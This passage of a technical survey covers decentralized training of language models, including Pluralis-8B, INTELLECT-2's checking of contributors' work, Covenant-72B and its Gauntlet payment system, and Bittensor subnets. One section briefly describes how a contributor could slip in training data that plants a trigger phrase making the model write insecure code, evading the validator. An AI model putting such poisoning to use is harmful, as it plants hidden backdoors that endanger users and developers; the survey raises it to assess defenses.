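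### Pluralis-8B

The next run, from May to June 2026, dropped the per-step exchange between machines with the same stage. Each machine now updated its own copy, and every 20 steps these machines averaged 5% of their parameters in the background. They chose a different 5% each time, so each parameter was averaged once every 400 steps. Activations still crossed the links at every step, compressed 100-fold.

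| | Node0-7.5B | Pluralis-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | just over 3 weeks | 40 days |
| Tokens | 36 billion | 500 billion |
| Tokens per second | at most 20,000 | about 170,000 |
| Final loss | 2.75 | 2.41 |
| Outside participation | 303 participants, over 1,700 cards | 330 machines, about 60 at a time |
| Connections | many below 100 Mbit/s | download of at least 200 Mbit/s |

For each unit of advertised chip speed, Pluralis-8B trained 63% as fast as a comparable model on H100s in a data center. All the machines together had the advertised speed of about 40 H100s, so roughly 25 H100s in one place would have done the same work. That loss of efficiency is modest given that machines joined 669 times and left 607 times.

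Avraham and colleagues compared Pluralis-8B's loss with that of a centralized run. The centralized run's loss was slightly lower over the 27,000 steps it lasted (Pluralis-8B took 60,000). Both runs used the same subspace restriction and sparse averaging, so the comparison measures the harm from unreliable machines, which was small, but not the harm from the restriction. Pluralis-8B has 8.6 billion trainable parameters, while an unrestricted model with the same layers would have about 12 billion. The team reports no comparison with an unrestricted model at this size.

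The run also depended heavily on Pluralis. The company provided all 24 machines in the first and last stages and four in each of the five middle stages, for a total of 44. The first and last stages alone made up 30% of total chip speed. Only Pluralis's machines calculated the averages, and its server controlled who could join. Many contributors had much better equipment than a home user. Their machines had a median of 504 gigabytes of ordinary memory and a median download speed of 703 megabits per second, and 22% of them used the L40S, a data-center card.

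Latency mattered more than it does in data parallelism. Machines with a delay below 20 milliseconds processed an average of 98 batches per minute, compared with 58 for those between 60 and 80 milliseconds. This was partly because the lower-latency machines tended to have better GPUs. Bandwidth above the required 200 megabits per second made no difference.

The team also tested a 1-billion-parameter model on machines that processed unequal amounts of text, with ratios of up to 10 to 1. The loss stayed close to that of a run with equal machines. Training slowed noticeably only when fewer than about 85% of the machines completed each round of averaging. These results are encouraging for mixed hardware, but all the machines had the same type of card, and the team created the differences by slowing the machines' connections.

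In Pluralis-8B, activations passed from one stage to the next through central programs. Pluralis' *What is Agora?* describes a newer run from September 2026, Pluralis-13B, in which machines sent activations directly to each other. The newer run was a test of the system and covered only 62.4 billion tokens.

### Experts on different machines and pipelines inside workers

Mixture-of-experts models offer another way to divide the work. In 2020 Ryabinin and Gusev proposed Learning@home, in which volunteers each host some of a model's experts. Activations travel to the machines that hold the experts chosen for each input. If one machine doesn't respond, training continues with the results from the others. But as in a pipeline, data has to cross the internet at every step.

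SPES, a more recent method, avoids this by having each machine train only some of the experts and periodically exchange the results. Each machine then needs gradients and optimizer values for only part of the model. The drawback is that each expert learns from less text, so SPES merges similar experts early in training to spread what they have learned. Its developers trained a 2-billion-parameter model on 16 separate L40S GPUs over the internet, and it performed comparably to centrally trained models. They also trained models with 7 and 9 billion parameters.

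*DiLoCoX* (2025) combines pipelines with local updates for models too large for a single server. Each worker is a group of chips that divides the model into stages. The workers train separately for many steps, then exchange compressed updates while the next round is under way. The team tested this with a 107-billion-parameter model and reported training 357 times as fast as with ordinary data parallelism at 1 gigabit per second. But the test lasted only 4,000 steps, and the team simulated the slow network by using software to limit bandwidth between chips in one cluster. The loss was also clearly higher, at 4.20 against 3.90 with data parallelism. The experiment therefore shows that the method is fast at this size, but not that it can produce a good model.

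### Matching the method to the hardware

If each worker has enough memory, it is better to give each one a complete copy of the model than to split the model between them. Data centers and owners of large eight-chip servers can then exchange updates rarely, ignore latency and keep training when another worker fails. If the model is too large for one server, they can run a pipeline over fast local links inside each worker, as in DiLoCoX, and use the slow links between workers only for occasional merging.

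For single gaming or workstation cards, a pipeline with compressed activations is the most convincing option so far. It also leaves fewer copies of the model to merge. If 10,000 cards each held one layer of an 80-layer model, they would form 125 copies instead of 10,000, which should avoid much of the penalty for adding workers. But each batch would have to cross about 160 links going forward and back. At 40 milliseconds per link, the delays would total more than six seconds, so the system would need many batches in progress to keep the cards busy. The slowest stage would also limit the speed of the whole pipeline. Pluralis-8B had only seven stages, and the 8-billion-parameter experiment on cloud servers had 32.

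The method currently suits cards in universities, offices and small data centers better than those in ordinary households because of the bandwidth it needs. Avraham and colleagues estimated that a machine in their run might have to send and receive 113 megabits per second, about twice the average American upload speed. Node0-7.5B accepted slower connections but trained far more slowly.

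## Reinforcement learning on scattered machines

The methods described so far are mainly for pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers use reinforcement learning to turn a pretrained model into a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. During reinforcement learning, the model attempts many problems and learns from its successes and failures. Most of this work does not need fast links between machines.

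### Generating, scoring and updating

One step of reinforcement learning has three parts:

1. The model makes several attempts at each of many problems.
2. A program scores each attempt, for example by comparing a mathematical answer with the known solution or by running code on tests. A correct attempt usually gets 1 and a wrong one 0.
3. The trainer adjusts the parameters so that the better attempts become more likely and the worse ones less likely.

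GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a common method, compares each attempt's score with the average for all attempts at the same problem. If 4 of 16 attempts are correct, the average score is 0.25, so each correct attempt has an advantage of 0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. Some versions also rescale these numbers. If all 16 succeed or all 16 fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

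The third part is ordinary training, which needs fast links because the chips have to average their gradients. The first part doesn't need fast links, because the machines that generate attempts don't have to communicate with each other. Each one receives the current model and sends back text. At 4 bytes per token, 4,096 attempts of 10,000 tokens each come to only about 160 megabytes. A slow machine returns fewer attempts but doesn't delay the others. Generation also takes less memory than training, about 2 bytes per parameter instead of 16.

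The large transfer is the updated model, which every generating machine needs. With 32 billion parameters at 16 bits each, it is 64 gigabytes. Contributors only have to download it. At average American internet speeds, that would take just under half an hour, compared with two and a half hours to upload the same amount.

### Learning from slightly old attempts

In synchronous reinforcement learning, the generating machines wait for each new version of the model, and the trainer waits for their attempts. Asynchronous training lets the machines keep generating with an older version while the trainer computes and sends out the next update.

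Overlapping the stages of training can save a lot of time. *INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) describes a run in which sending out the new model took 14 minutes, collecting a batch of checked attempts took 22 and training on it took another 22. These stages would take 58 minutes per step if done in sequence. The team overlapped them and kept the training chips almost constantly busy, which implies a step about every 22 minutes. The attempts came from a model two steps old.

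Old attempts do less harm than late updates in asynchronous versions of DiLoCo, because only the text is old and the trainer still computes every gradient from its current parameters. A correct solution is still correct two steps later, although the current model might no longer make the mistakes found in old attempts. In a test with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, Jaghouar and colleagues found that rewards rose just as fast with attempts up to four steps old as with synchronous training.

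### INTELLECT-2

INTELLECT-2 was Prime Intellect's attempt at reinforcement learning on strangers' hardware. The company started from QwQ-32B, a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model from Alibaba, and trained it on 259,000 mathematics problems and 26,000 programming problems. The experiments lasted two weeks. For each training step, contributors' machines made 16 attempts at each of 256 problems.

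Anyone could join the generation work without permission, and Epoch AI counts more than 800 participating machines. The acknowledgements list 18 contributors, so some of them probably supplied many machines. Prime Intellect itself updated the model on its own trusted cluster and ran the software that assigned the work.

To distribute each new version, the company cut the file into pieces and sent them through relay servers. Contributors could start downloading before the relays had the whole file. Their machines chose relays at random so that they didn't all crowd onto one server, but favored those that had recently been fast and reliable. Each machine then compared a checksum of the assembled file with the trainer's and discarded the file if the two differed. Sending 62 gigabytes to all machines took 14 minutes on average, or about 590 megabits per second. The team didn't let contributors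 pass pieces to each other, because that would have revealed their internet addresses and exposed them to attacks.

Generation used about 4.5 times as much computing as training, even though generating a token takes about 2 operations per parameter and training on it takes 6. One reason is that the trainer discarded every problem on which all 16 attempts got the same score, so contributors had to keep generating until they had filled a batch with useful problems. Generation also uses chips inefficiently, because they spend much of their time fetching parameters from memory. If the 4.5 figure counts only operations performed, the trainer must have used fewer than one in ten of the generated tokens, but the figure may instead reflect the capacity of the chips involved.

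### Checking strangers' attempts

A contributor who gets credit for attempts has reasons to cheat, for example by running a smaller model. Prime Intellect's main defense was TOPLOC, in which each machine records a compact fingerprint of the model's internal activations every 32 tokens as it generates text. A trusted validator later runs the text through the real model and compares the activations with the fingerprints. The validator can process all the tokens at once instead of producing them one by one, so checking is up to 100 times faster than generating. Recording the fingerprints slows generation by only about 1%.

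A contributor could still get valid fingerprints by writing the text with a small model and then running it through the large one. Validators therefore also checked the probability of each token under the large model, since text from a small model contains too many tokens that are unlikely under the large one. A contributor might also cut attempts short to save work, so each attempt had to end either at the maximum length or with an end marker to which the model gave a probability above 10%. A formula based on the machine's address and the step number chose the problems, so contributors couldn't pick easy ones.

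Validators checked a random sample of the submissions, usually within a minute. If a submission failed, the company rejected it, penalized the contributor and removed the machine from the pool. The scores were less well protected, because contributors' machines ran the programming tests and the checks that Jaghouar and colleagues list only require the reported rewards to lie within a permitted range. Attempts are still more convenient to outsource than pretraining, because a validator would have to repeat much of the work to check a pretraining update directly.

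### Did the model get better?

On Prime Intellect's own tests, INTELLECT-2 was slightly better than QwQ-32B at mathematics and programming and slightly worse at following instructions:

| Test | QwQ-32B | INTELLECT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 76.6 | 78.8 |
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 64.8 | 64.9 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 66.1 | 67.8 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 66.3 | 66.8 |
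| IFEval (following instructions) | 83.4 | 81.5 |

These differences are too small to show a real improvement. AIME 2024 has only 30 questions, so one question is worth 3.3 points, which is more than INTELLECT-2's lead. For *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) ran nine smaller models repeatedly on such tests and found that changing only the random seed produced a standard deviation of 5 to 15 points in the scores.

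Kryś and colleagues cite *A Sober Look*, by Hochlehnert's team, for the finding that INTELLECT-2 seems to do worse than its base model. That paper's main results table covers only models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, so it doesn't show how much worse. Kryś and colleagues leave open whether the decentralized procedure or more general flaws in reinforcement learning caused the drop.

The general flaws seem the more likely explanation. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that reinforcement learning usually brought no significant gain to small models that already reasoned well, and that some of the gains on AIME 2024 disappeared on AIME 2025. None of these models were trained on scattered machines.

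INTELLECT-2 also had a second goal that may have got in the way. Its users were supposed to be able to set how long the model thinks, so the reward included a penalty for missing a target length:

reward = score − 0.0003 × |target length − actual length|

A correct answer that missed its target length by 5,000 tokens earned 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, less than a wrong answer of exactly the target length. The team took this length penalty from a method called L1. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that no L1 model was more accurate than the model it started from. INTELLECT-2 also didn't learn to keep to its target lengths.

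Training was also unstable. GRPO multiplies each token's advantage by the ratio of its new probability to its old one. It limits how high this ratio can go for tokens from good attempts, but not for tokens from bad ones. If the probability of a token from a bad attempt rises from 1% to 50%, an advantage of −0.25 becomes −12.5, which can destabilize the whole model. The team capped the ratio at 4, which reduces the result to −1. This helped, but all of the preliminary runs eventually collapsed. QwQ-32B was less stable than a similar model, perhaps because it had already been through a lot of reinforcement learning.

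Jaghouar and colleagues also attribute the small gains to this earlier training. But QwQ-32B evidently had some room to improve, since *RLAX* (2025) reports a 12.8% gain in the share of problems it solved in at least one of eight attempts, after less than 13 hours of training on 1,024 of Google's TPU v5p chips. The measure is different, so the two results are hard to compare. Nobody has published a run of INTELLECT-2's exact recipe in a single data center, which would show whether scattering the work did any harm.

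### INTELLECT-3 and Prime Intellect's change of direction

Prime Intellect trained its next model, INTELLECT-3, centrally on up to 512 Nvidia H200 chips. *INTELLECT-3* (Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues, 2025) describes a mixture-of-experts model with 106 billion parameters, built on GLM-4.5-Air from the Chinese company Z.ai. The model scored 90.8% on AIME 2024 and 88.0% on AIME 2025. On programming, it did 8% better than Z.ai's own finished version of the same base model.

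The team said it wanted to give open-source developers reinforcement learning tools as good as those inside the leading companies, a goal that doesn't require scattered hardware. There was probably also a practical reason to use one cluster, where frequent updates to the model are far easier. INTELLECT-3 takes up 212 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter, and each new version would have taken 48 minutes to send at INTELLECT-2's speed. During training, the generating machines stopped in the middle of an attempt, loaded the new parameters and carried on, so a single attempt could come from several versions of the model. The system discarded attempts that spanned too many versions.

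INTELLECT-3 still kept training and generation on separate chips and ran them asynchronously. Each generating server worked independently, and Senghaas and colleagues found that output grew in proportion to the number of servers. They also designed the software so that generation could run across several clusters. The model is therefore good evidence for the method, but not for using it on volunteer hardware.

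Today Prime Intellect mainly sells infrastructure. Customers of its Hosted Training service supply the problems and the scoring rules, and the company runs the trainer and the generating machines. The service trains a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra parameters, and leaves the original model unchanged. Prime Intellect's *Leveraging NVIDIA to Build the Open Superintelligence Stack* (2026) mentions thousands of hosted training runs. The company also launched a coding agent in August 2026, which had more than 300,000 downloads by October, according to *Rewriting Prime Agent in Rust* (Thomas, Müller and Karten, 2026).

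### Newer systems

At the end of 2025, Epoch AI still considered INTELLECT-2 the largest decentralized reinforcement-learning run. The notable work of 2026 has been research systems that generate attempts on cheap rented chips in many places, rather than larger community runs.

*AuroraRL* (2026) shrinks the broadcast by sending just the parameters that changed. Only about 1% change in each step, probably because most updates are so small that they vanish in rounding. For a 32-billion-parameter model, with 2 bytes for each value and 4 for its position, the message would shrink from 64 gigabytes to about 2, which an average American connection could download in under a minute. Unlike gradient compression in pretraining, this method loses no information. The trainer sends the changes to one relay in each region, which passes them on to nearby machines.

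*ECHO-2* (2026) lets the user set a maximum age for attempts and calculates how many generating machines are needed to keep the trainer busy. These machines also help pass new versions of the model to each other. Both systems keep the trainer in one place.

Large companies and laboratories also use asynchronous training in their own data centers. *RollArt* (2025) describes a week-long run on 3,000 chips with a model of several hundred billion parameters, and the *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes an asynchronous stage followed by a synchronous one. Moving generation to distant machines is therefore a fairly small change to a standard method.

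### How much of the work can move elsewhere

When generation uses 4.5 times as much computing as training, the trainer accounts for only 18% of the total, and the other 82% can be done almost anywhere. Jaghouar and colleagues expect generation's share to grow as models tackle harder problems, because the models will learn nothing from more of their attempts. A rough measure of this effect is the chance that a group of 16 attempts contains both successes and failures, which is 1 − p¹⁶ − (1 − p)¹⁶ if each attempt has a chance p of success.

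| Chance that one attempt succeeds | Groups that teach something | Attempts needed per useful group |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | almost 100% | 16 |
| 10% | 81% | 20 |
| 1% | 15% | 108 |
| 0.1% | 1.6% | about 1,000 |

Developers will rarely reach the last row because they avoid hopeless problems. But if generation took 20 times as much compute as training, the trainer's share would fall below 5%. A model's development depends less on fast links as more of its ability comes from its own attempts, and a rule that counted only pretraining compute would exclude this work.

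The trainer still needs a proper cluster, which must grow with the model. Jaghouar and colleagues suggest that developers could spread out the updates too, by training several copies of the model on different kinds of problems and merging them with a method like DiLoCo, but they haven't tested this. Not every home computer can handle generation. An owner needs at least three 24-gigabyte gaming cards just to hold a 32-billion-parameter model, unless several owners divide its layers among their machines.

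Reinforcement learning also needs a capable model to start from, since a model that never solves a problem has no successes to learn from. Both INTELLECT-2 and INTELLECT-3 began with models that large companies had trained and released.

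## What open training runs over the internet have produced

Open projects have also pretrained models from scratch. The three main runs are INTELLECT-1 by Prime Intellect, Consilience 40B by Nous Research and Covenant-72B by Covenant AI. In all three, each worker held a complete copy of the model, so contributors needed large servers.

| | INTELLECT-1 | Consilience 40B | Covenant-72B |
|---|---|---|---|
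| Date | October–November 2024 | last checkpoint August 2025 | started September 2025, released March 2026 |
| Parameters | 10 billion | 40 billion | 72 billion |
| Tokens | 1 trillion | 1.2 trillion | 1.1 trillion |
| Compute (FLOP) | 6 × 10^22 | 2.9 × 10^23 | 4.8 × 10^23 |
| Participants | 30 contributors, up to 14 workers at once | providers approved by Nous Research | at least 70 accounts, about 17 workers per merge |
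| Chips | up to 112 H100s | – | at least 8 B200s per worker |
| Method | DiLoCo, exchange every 100 steps | DeMo, exchange every step | SparseLoCo, exchange every 30 steps |
| Time spent computing | 83–96% | – | 94.5% |
| MMLU | 32.7% | 24.2% | 67.1% |
| HellaSwag | 70.3% | 63.7% | 80.6% |
| ARC-Challenge | 44.8% | 31.1% | 56.8% |

The test scores come from Lidin and colleagues, who ran the same tests on all three models for their report on Covenant-72B. MMLU consists of exam questions with four possible answers, so guessing gives 25%. ARC-Challenge consists of school science questions. The compute figures are 6 × parameters × tokens.

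### INTELLECT-1

Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1 in 42 days on eight-H100 servers in the United States, Europe and Asia. The number of servers grew from 4 to 14. They exchanged 8-bit pseudo-gradients after every 38 minutes of training, which cut traffic 400-fold compared with a 32-bit exchange at every step.

The time per exchange depended on distance. Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues (2024), in *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report*, give a median of 103 seconds among American servers, 382 seconds with European servers included and 469 seconds with Asian ones as well. The servers therefore spent 95.7%, 85.6% and 83.0% of each round computing. (Lidin's team cites a slightly longer global exchange of 8.3 minutes, which gives 82.1%.)

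These percentages leave out every other kind of interruption. The final phase of training began at step 74,700, about 80% of the way through, which implies about 930 rounds. At 46 minutes each, those rounds would have taken about 30 days, but training took 42. Some of the extra time was spent adding servers, because all the others stopped for 30 to 60 minutes while a new one downloaded the model. The team also had to return to a saved copy of the model after 4 of 12 servers dropped out together.

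INTELLECT-1 was mediocre for its size. On the team's own tests, which included worked examples, it scored 37.5% on MMLU and 72.3% on HellaSwag, compared with 46.9% and 81.1% for Meta's LLaMA-13B, an early 2023 model also trained on 1 trillion tokens. Epoch AI rates INTELLECT-1 more favorably, putting its general capability close to that of Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, a model from the same period that used a similar amount of compute. The chat version scored 49.9% on MMLU, but its fine-tuning drew on the outputs of Meta's far larger Llama-3.1-405B, so that score is little evidence of how well the internet run worked.

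### Consilience 40B

Nous Research's *Democratizing AI* announced a much larger run of 20 trillion tokens for Consilience on Psyche, the company's network for training over the internet. Workers exchanged updates at every step using a version of DeMo that sends only the sign of each selected value, which made messages more than three times smaller. They began each step while the previous updates were still in transit.

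The run ended after about 1.2 trillion tokens, 6% of the planned total. Its MMLU score is no better than guessing, and INTELLECT-1, which used about a fifth of the compute, beat it on all seven tests that Lidin's team ran. The weak results may be partly due to the data, since Nous chose broad web text over data that raises benchmark scores and intended to release a first version without annealing, a final phase on higher-quality text. The run also stopped too early to get most of the gains that come from lowering the learning rate. But the gap is large, and without a centralized run on the same data, nobody can say how much of it is due to DeMo.

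Nous Research's *The Next Phase of Psyche* presented Consilience as proof that training over internet connections works at this size, and said the project's focus would shift from proving this to improving performance. Psyche would now train many models in parallel, starting with small experiments to find the best mix of data. The PsycheFoundation's model list shows a series of 4-billion-parameter models after the last Consilience checkpoint.

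Psyche has since produced a better-controlled result, though in fine-tuning. For Hermes 4.3, Nous Research fine-tuned two copies of ByteDance's open model Seed-OSS-36B, one with AdamW in a conventional cluster and the other on 24 Psyche nodes in different data centers. *Introducing Hermes 4.3* reports that the Psyche run processed 144,000 tokens per second and lost no time to communication, and that its model scored higher on a range of tests. This is good evidence that the method works for fine-tuning, but fine-tuning changes a model much less than pretraining does.

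### Covenant-72B

Covenant AI started its run on September 12, 2025, on Bittensor, a blockchain network that pays participants in its own token. Bittensor is divided into subnets, each with its own task and payment rules, and Covenant AI used Subnet 3. In each round, workers trained for about 20 minutes and uploaded their compressed updates to Cloudflare, a cloud storage provider. A participant called a validator, which scores the others' work, then chose up to 20 updates for all workers to download and merge.

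The exchange took 70 seconds on average, so workers spent 1,200 of every 1,270 seconds, or 94.5%, in the computing phase. INTELLECT-1's exchanges took almost seven times as long, even though its model was a seventh of the size. Most of the improvement comes from SparseLoCo's 146-fold compression.

The 94.5% figure overstates the run's efficiency. An average of 24.4 workers submitted updates in each round, but only 16.9 updates went into the model, so nearly a third of the submissions were unused. Some failed the validator's checks, and the system also kept a few spare workers to replace any that dropped out.

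The chips also ran well below their advertised speed. Each worker processed 192 sequences of 2,048 tokens per step, or 11.8 million tokens per round. At 6 operations per parameter per token, that is 5.1 × 10^18 FLOP in 20 minutes, about a quarter of the theoretical maximum for eight B200s at 16-bit precision. INTELLECT-1's H100s reached 43% of their maximum.

With 20 workers, these settings give about 186,000 tokens per second, or 8 × 10^16 FLOP per second. About 200 H100s in one data center could match that at 40% of their peak speed. Epoch AI's December 2025 estimate of the network's effective throughput, 9 × 10^17 FLOP per second, must be far too high. At that speed the whole run would have taken six days, and 160 B200s could not reach it at 16-bit precision even in theory.

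The exact number of tokens is uncertain because workers sent in updates without the text they had processed, and they were free to speed up their own software. Covenant AI's progress report *Checkpoint-One* describes how the team estimated the total from the number of workers and the standard settings, then corrected for failed uploads.

The number of participants is also an estimate. Lidin and colleagues counted at least 70 accounts and treat this as the minimum number of participants, because accounts can change hands. But one owner can hold several accounts, so there may have been fewer than 70 people or companies.

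### How good is Covenant-72B?

Lidin's team compared the model with K2, from the open research project LLM360, and Meta's LLaMA-2-70B. Both are similar in size and were trained in ordinary data centers.

| | Covenant-72B | K2 | LLaMA-2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 72 billion | 65 billion | 70 billion |
| Tokens | 1.1 trillion | 1.4 trillion | 2 trillion |
| Compute (FLOP) | 4.8 × 10^23 | 5.5 × 10^23 | 8.4 × 10^23 |
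| MMLU | 67.1 | 65.5 | 65.6 |
| ARC-Challenge | 56.8 | 53.8 | 57.4 |
| ARC-Easy | 80.9 | 76.0 | 79.6 |
| PIQA | 81.6 | 82.5 | 82.6 |
| OpenBookQA | 44.0 | 48.0 | 49.4 |
| HellaSwag | 80.6 | 82.9 | 84.3 |
| WinoGrande | 75.9 | 76.4 | 80.4 |
| Average of the seven tests | 69.6 | 69.3 | 71.3 |

The widely cited MMLU result is one of Covenant-72B's best. The model beats LLaMA-2-70B on only two of the seven tests, though it was trained with little more than half as much compute. It beats K2 on three tests and loses on four, and the two models' averages are almost the same. Covenant's chat version is better than K2's at following instructions (64.7% against 45.5%) but worse at grade-school mathematics (63.9% against 79.0%).

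The comparison is uncontrolled because the three models differ in their training texts, tokenizers and recipes as well as in where they were trained. Covenant's last 14 billion training tokens were a special mixture that included instructions, code and mathematics. This phase raised scores on the harder tests but slightly lowered them on some of the easier ones. Lidin's team also saw gains on MMLU and ARC in small experiments that compared their method with AdamW on the same data. They attribute the remaining differences mainly to data and recipes.

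A proper test of whether low-communication training reduces quality would train the same model on the same text in one data center, which would cost roughly as much as the original run. Without that comparison, the benchmarks can rule out a severe loss of quality but not a moderate one. If low-communication training had wasted 20 or 30% of the compute, better data could easily have offset the effect on the scores.

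Both comparison models were also old. Meta released LLaMA 2 in 2023, as Clark pointed out in *ImportAI 449*, and K2 dates from 2024. By the time Covenant-72B appeared in March 2026, developers had much better data and methods. The run is still the strongest evidence so far that independent contributors can pretrain a large, useful model over the internet, but large companies had trained better models years earlier.

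### Paying strangers for useful updates

Covenant let anyone join, so it needed a way to find out whether workers had done anything useful. Its system, Gauntlet, doesn't repeat their training but tests whether an update improves the model. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*, describe the main test. The validator measures the model's loss on a random sample of text, applies a small part of one worker's update and measures the loss again:

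score = loss(θ) − loss(θ − β × Δᵢ)

Here θ is the shared model, Δᵢ is the worker's update and β is a step size smaller than the learning rate. If the loss falls from 2.500 to 2.496, the score is 0.004. An update that raises the loss gets a negative score.

Raw scores vary a lot from round to round, even when a worker does nothing differently. The order of the workers within a round is more stable, so the validator converts it into a long-term rating with OpenSkill, a system for ranking players in online games. The validator needs to test only a few workers per round. In a simulation, a worker that processed twice as much text soon earned a higher rating, and one that had fallen three rounds behind soon earned a lower one.

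A worker could still do well by copying someone else's update. To prevent this, Gauntlet assigns each worker its own text for the round. An honest worker's update should help more with the assigned text than with other text, while a copied update should help about equally with both. The validator tests the update on both, recording +1 if it helps more with the assigned text and −1 if it doesn't. It keeps a running average of these results, μ, which tends to stay positive for honest workers and near zero for copiers.

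Faster checks cover more of the workers. The validator confirms that an update arrived on time and in the right format, and compares a few of the worker's parameters with its own to see whether the two models still match. Each failure multiplies μ by 0.75, so five failures in a row cut it by about three-quarters. The worker's final score is μ times its rating, and payment depends on the square of its lead over the lowest-scoring worker:

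share of payment = (score − lowest score)² ÷ (sum of the same figure for all workers)

Three workers with scores of 1, 3 and 5 would receive 0%, 20% and 80%. The team wanted owners to combine their chips into one strong worker instead of registering many weak ones.

Gauntlet also limits the size of each update, because one very large update could wreck the model before the validator lowered its sender's score. The first run scaled all updates to the same length. Covenant-72B scaled them relative to the median length, so that no worker could dominate the average.

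The first public test trained a 1.2-billion-parameter model for 20,000 rounds, using the best 15 workers in each round. The model scored 51.0% on HellaSwag, the same as a model trained with AdamW for the same number of steps. But the workers had processed between 100 and 200 billion tokens and the AdamW model 120 billion, so the result doesn't show that the two methods work equally well with the same amount of text.

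### Cheating and sabotage that remain possible

Gauntlet checks whether an update is useful, not whether it is safe. A contributor could train on the assigned text but also add examples that teach the model to write insecure code whenever a certain phrase appears. The update would still lower the loss on ordinary text, and the validator's random samples would almost certainly not contain the phrase. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge more generally that some malicious behavior may escape the scoring.

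The limit on each update's size is weak protection against someone who controls many workers. An attacker who ran nine servers of eight B200s each, and kept all nine among the 20 selected workers, would have supplied nearly half of every merge. The payment formula makes running several weak workers less profitable than running one strong one, but that may not deter someone who wants to sabotage the training.

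Partial copying is also hard to rule out. A worker that combined another's update with a little training on its own assigned text could pass both loss tests. The main obstacle to such copying is that all workers upload during the same short period, so a copier has to be quick.

Nous Research explored a more direct approach for Psyche, in which several workers repeat the same computation and compare results. The results never match exactly. Computers round numbers as they add them, so adding three numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total, and these differences accumulate over billions of operations. The models on different workers also diverge slightly under DeMo. A checker therefore has to tolerate some difference to avoid rejecting honest work, but if it tolerates too much, an attacker can push the model a little in the same direction at every step. Nous Research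 called practical verification "still an open problem" and measured three kinds of similarity at once to make cheating harder.

Pretraining work can't be checked as reliably, or with as little computation, as the reinforcement-learning attempts Prime Intellect checked for INTELLECT-2. Organizers can instead admit only contributors they trust, as the INTELLECT-1 and Consilience teams did.

### Who controlled the runs

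Prime Intellect kept control of INTELLECT-1 but published the code, data and model. Tom's Guide's *Is this the future of AI?* reported during the run that people could contribute only by renting H100s the company had selected, through its own platform. Some of the 30 contributors may therefore have supplied money rather than their own hardware.

In Psyche, a program on the Solana blockchain took over part of the coordination from Nous Research. It kept the list of participants, assigned the data and moved the run from one phase to the next. Workers sent updates directly to each other, and some saved copies of the model to the public site Hugging Face. But Nous Research's *Announcing Nous Psyche on Solana* said the company would screen providers during the test phase and open the network to everyone later.

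Covenant-72B was the most open to strangers. Contributors didn't have to apply and could modify their own software. The hardware requirement still kept most people out, because a server with eight B200s draws more than 10 kilowatts and very few people could run one at home. BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* is therefore misleading when it describes the contributors as anonymous miners "on home internet connections".

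Much of the run also remained centralized. Covenant AI wrote the standard software, prepared the data and set the training schedule. It held the learning rate steady for 13,500 steps when fewer workers than expected joined, and lowered the outer learning rate from 1 to 0.65 when progress stalled. All updates passed through Cloudflare. In Gauntlet, the validator that has deposited the most tokens supplies the official copy of the model and the list of selected workers. Covenant AI reported that this validator sometimes ran out of memory, which could leave workers out of sync.

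A run of this kind also depends on whoever controls the underlying network's payments, as a dispute over Bittensor shows. Covenant AI left Bittensor on April 9, 2026, a month after releasing the model. The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026) reports that Covenant's founder, Sam Dare, accused Bittensor's co-founder Jacob Steeves of secretly keeping control of the network and of suspending payments to Covenant's subnets. In The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit*, Steeves denied having the power to stop those payments. The public record doesn't settle who was right.

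### Subnet 3 after Covenant

Steeves relaunched Subnet 3 within days under the name Teutonic and announced plans to train a 1-trillion-parameter model. TAO Daily's *Teutonic Is Live. Const Is Cooking*, an article on a Bittensor community site, quotes Steeves as promising a 1-billion-parameter model in a week and a 30-billion-parameter one in a month. BlockEden.xyz gave mid-to-late May 2026 as the date for the trillion-parameter run.

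In the new subnet, unlike Covenant's, each contributor, or miner, downloads the current best model and tries to improve it alone, with any data and hardware. A validator then compares the old and new models on the same text. If the new one is clearly better, it becomes the "king", and its owner receives the payments until another model replaces it. Steeves argued that the earlier system had forced everyone onto the same hardware and left little room for new ideas.

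This system needs very little communication, but it doesn't pool computing power as DiLoCo and SparseLoCo do. If ten miners work at the same time, only the winner's improvement goes into the model, and the others must start again from the new king. A larger model would still need a miner with enough chips to train all of it. Bittensor's Subnet 9 had already tried something similar. Quinque, Aboudib and colleagues (2025) write in *Incentivised Orchestrated Training Architecture (IOTA)* that its winner-takes-all payments encouraged miners to hoard their models, and that every miner had to fit a whole model on its own hardware. Their company, Macrocosmos, therefore switched Subnet 9 to pipeline parallelism. Victor reports in *Bittensor This Week* that an early pretraining run of its 100-billion-parameter model, Orion 100B, reached over 65% of a data center's efficiency.

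Teutonic has grown much more slowly than Steeves promised. TAO Daily's *Everything Bittensor Shipped in 7 Days* reported that the 1-billion-parameter run had ended and a 3.3-billion-parameter run had started. The main contest ran from June 2 to August 10, 2026, and produced an 8.6-billion-parameter model, which the subnet markets as 10B. Of 2,163 challenges, 203 succeeded.

dendriteholdings' *Teutonic-I 10B*, the model's official description, gives it 75.3% on MMLU, well above Covenant-72B's 67.1%, and a higher average over 11 tests (62.3% against 57.6%). If the scores hold up, this is an impressive result for such a small model. They are difficult to interpret, however. The description does not name the 12 datasets used in the contest or say whether anyone checked them for benchmark questions, and it leaves out details needed to repeat the tests. Miners could also have trained on text from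 much stronger models. The result is therefore better evidence for competition and newer data than for training over the internet.

The trillion-parameter model had not appeared by August 2026. *Teutonic-II 110B Genesis*, by greyAll, describes the next model in the series, which has about 110 billion parameters, a ninth of the promised size. It was released with random weights, before any pretraining. It is a mixture-of-experts model that uses about 7.3 billion parameters for each token, so training it takes slightly less compute per token than training the 8.6-billion-parameter model did.

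### CrowdGPT

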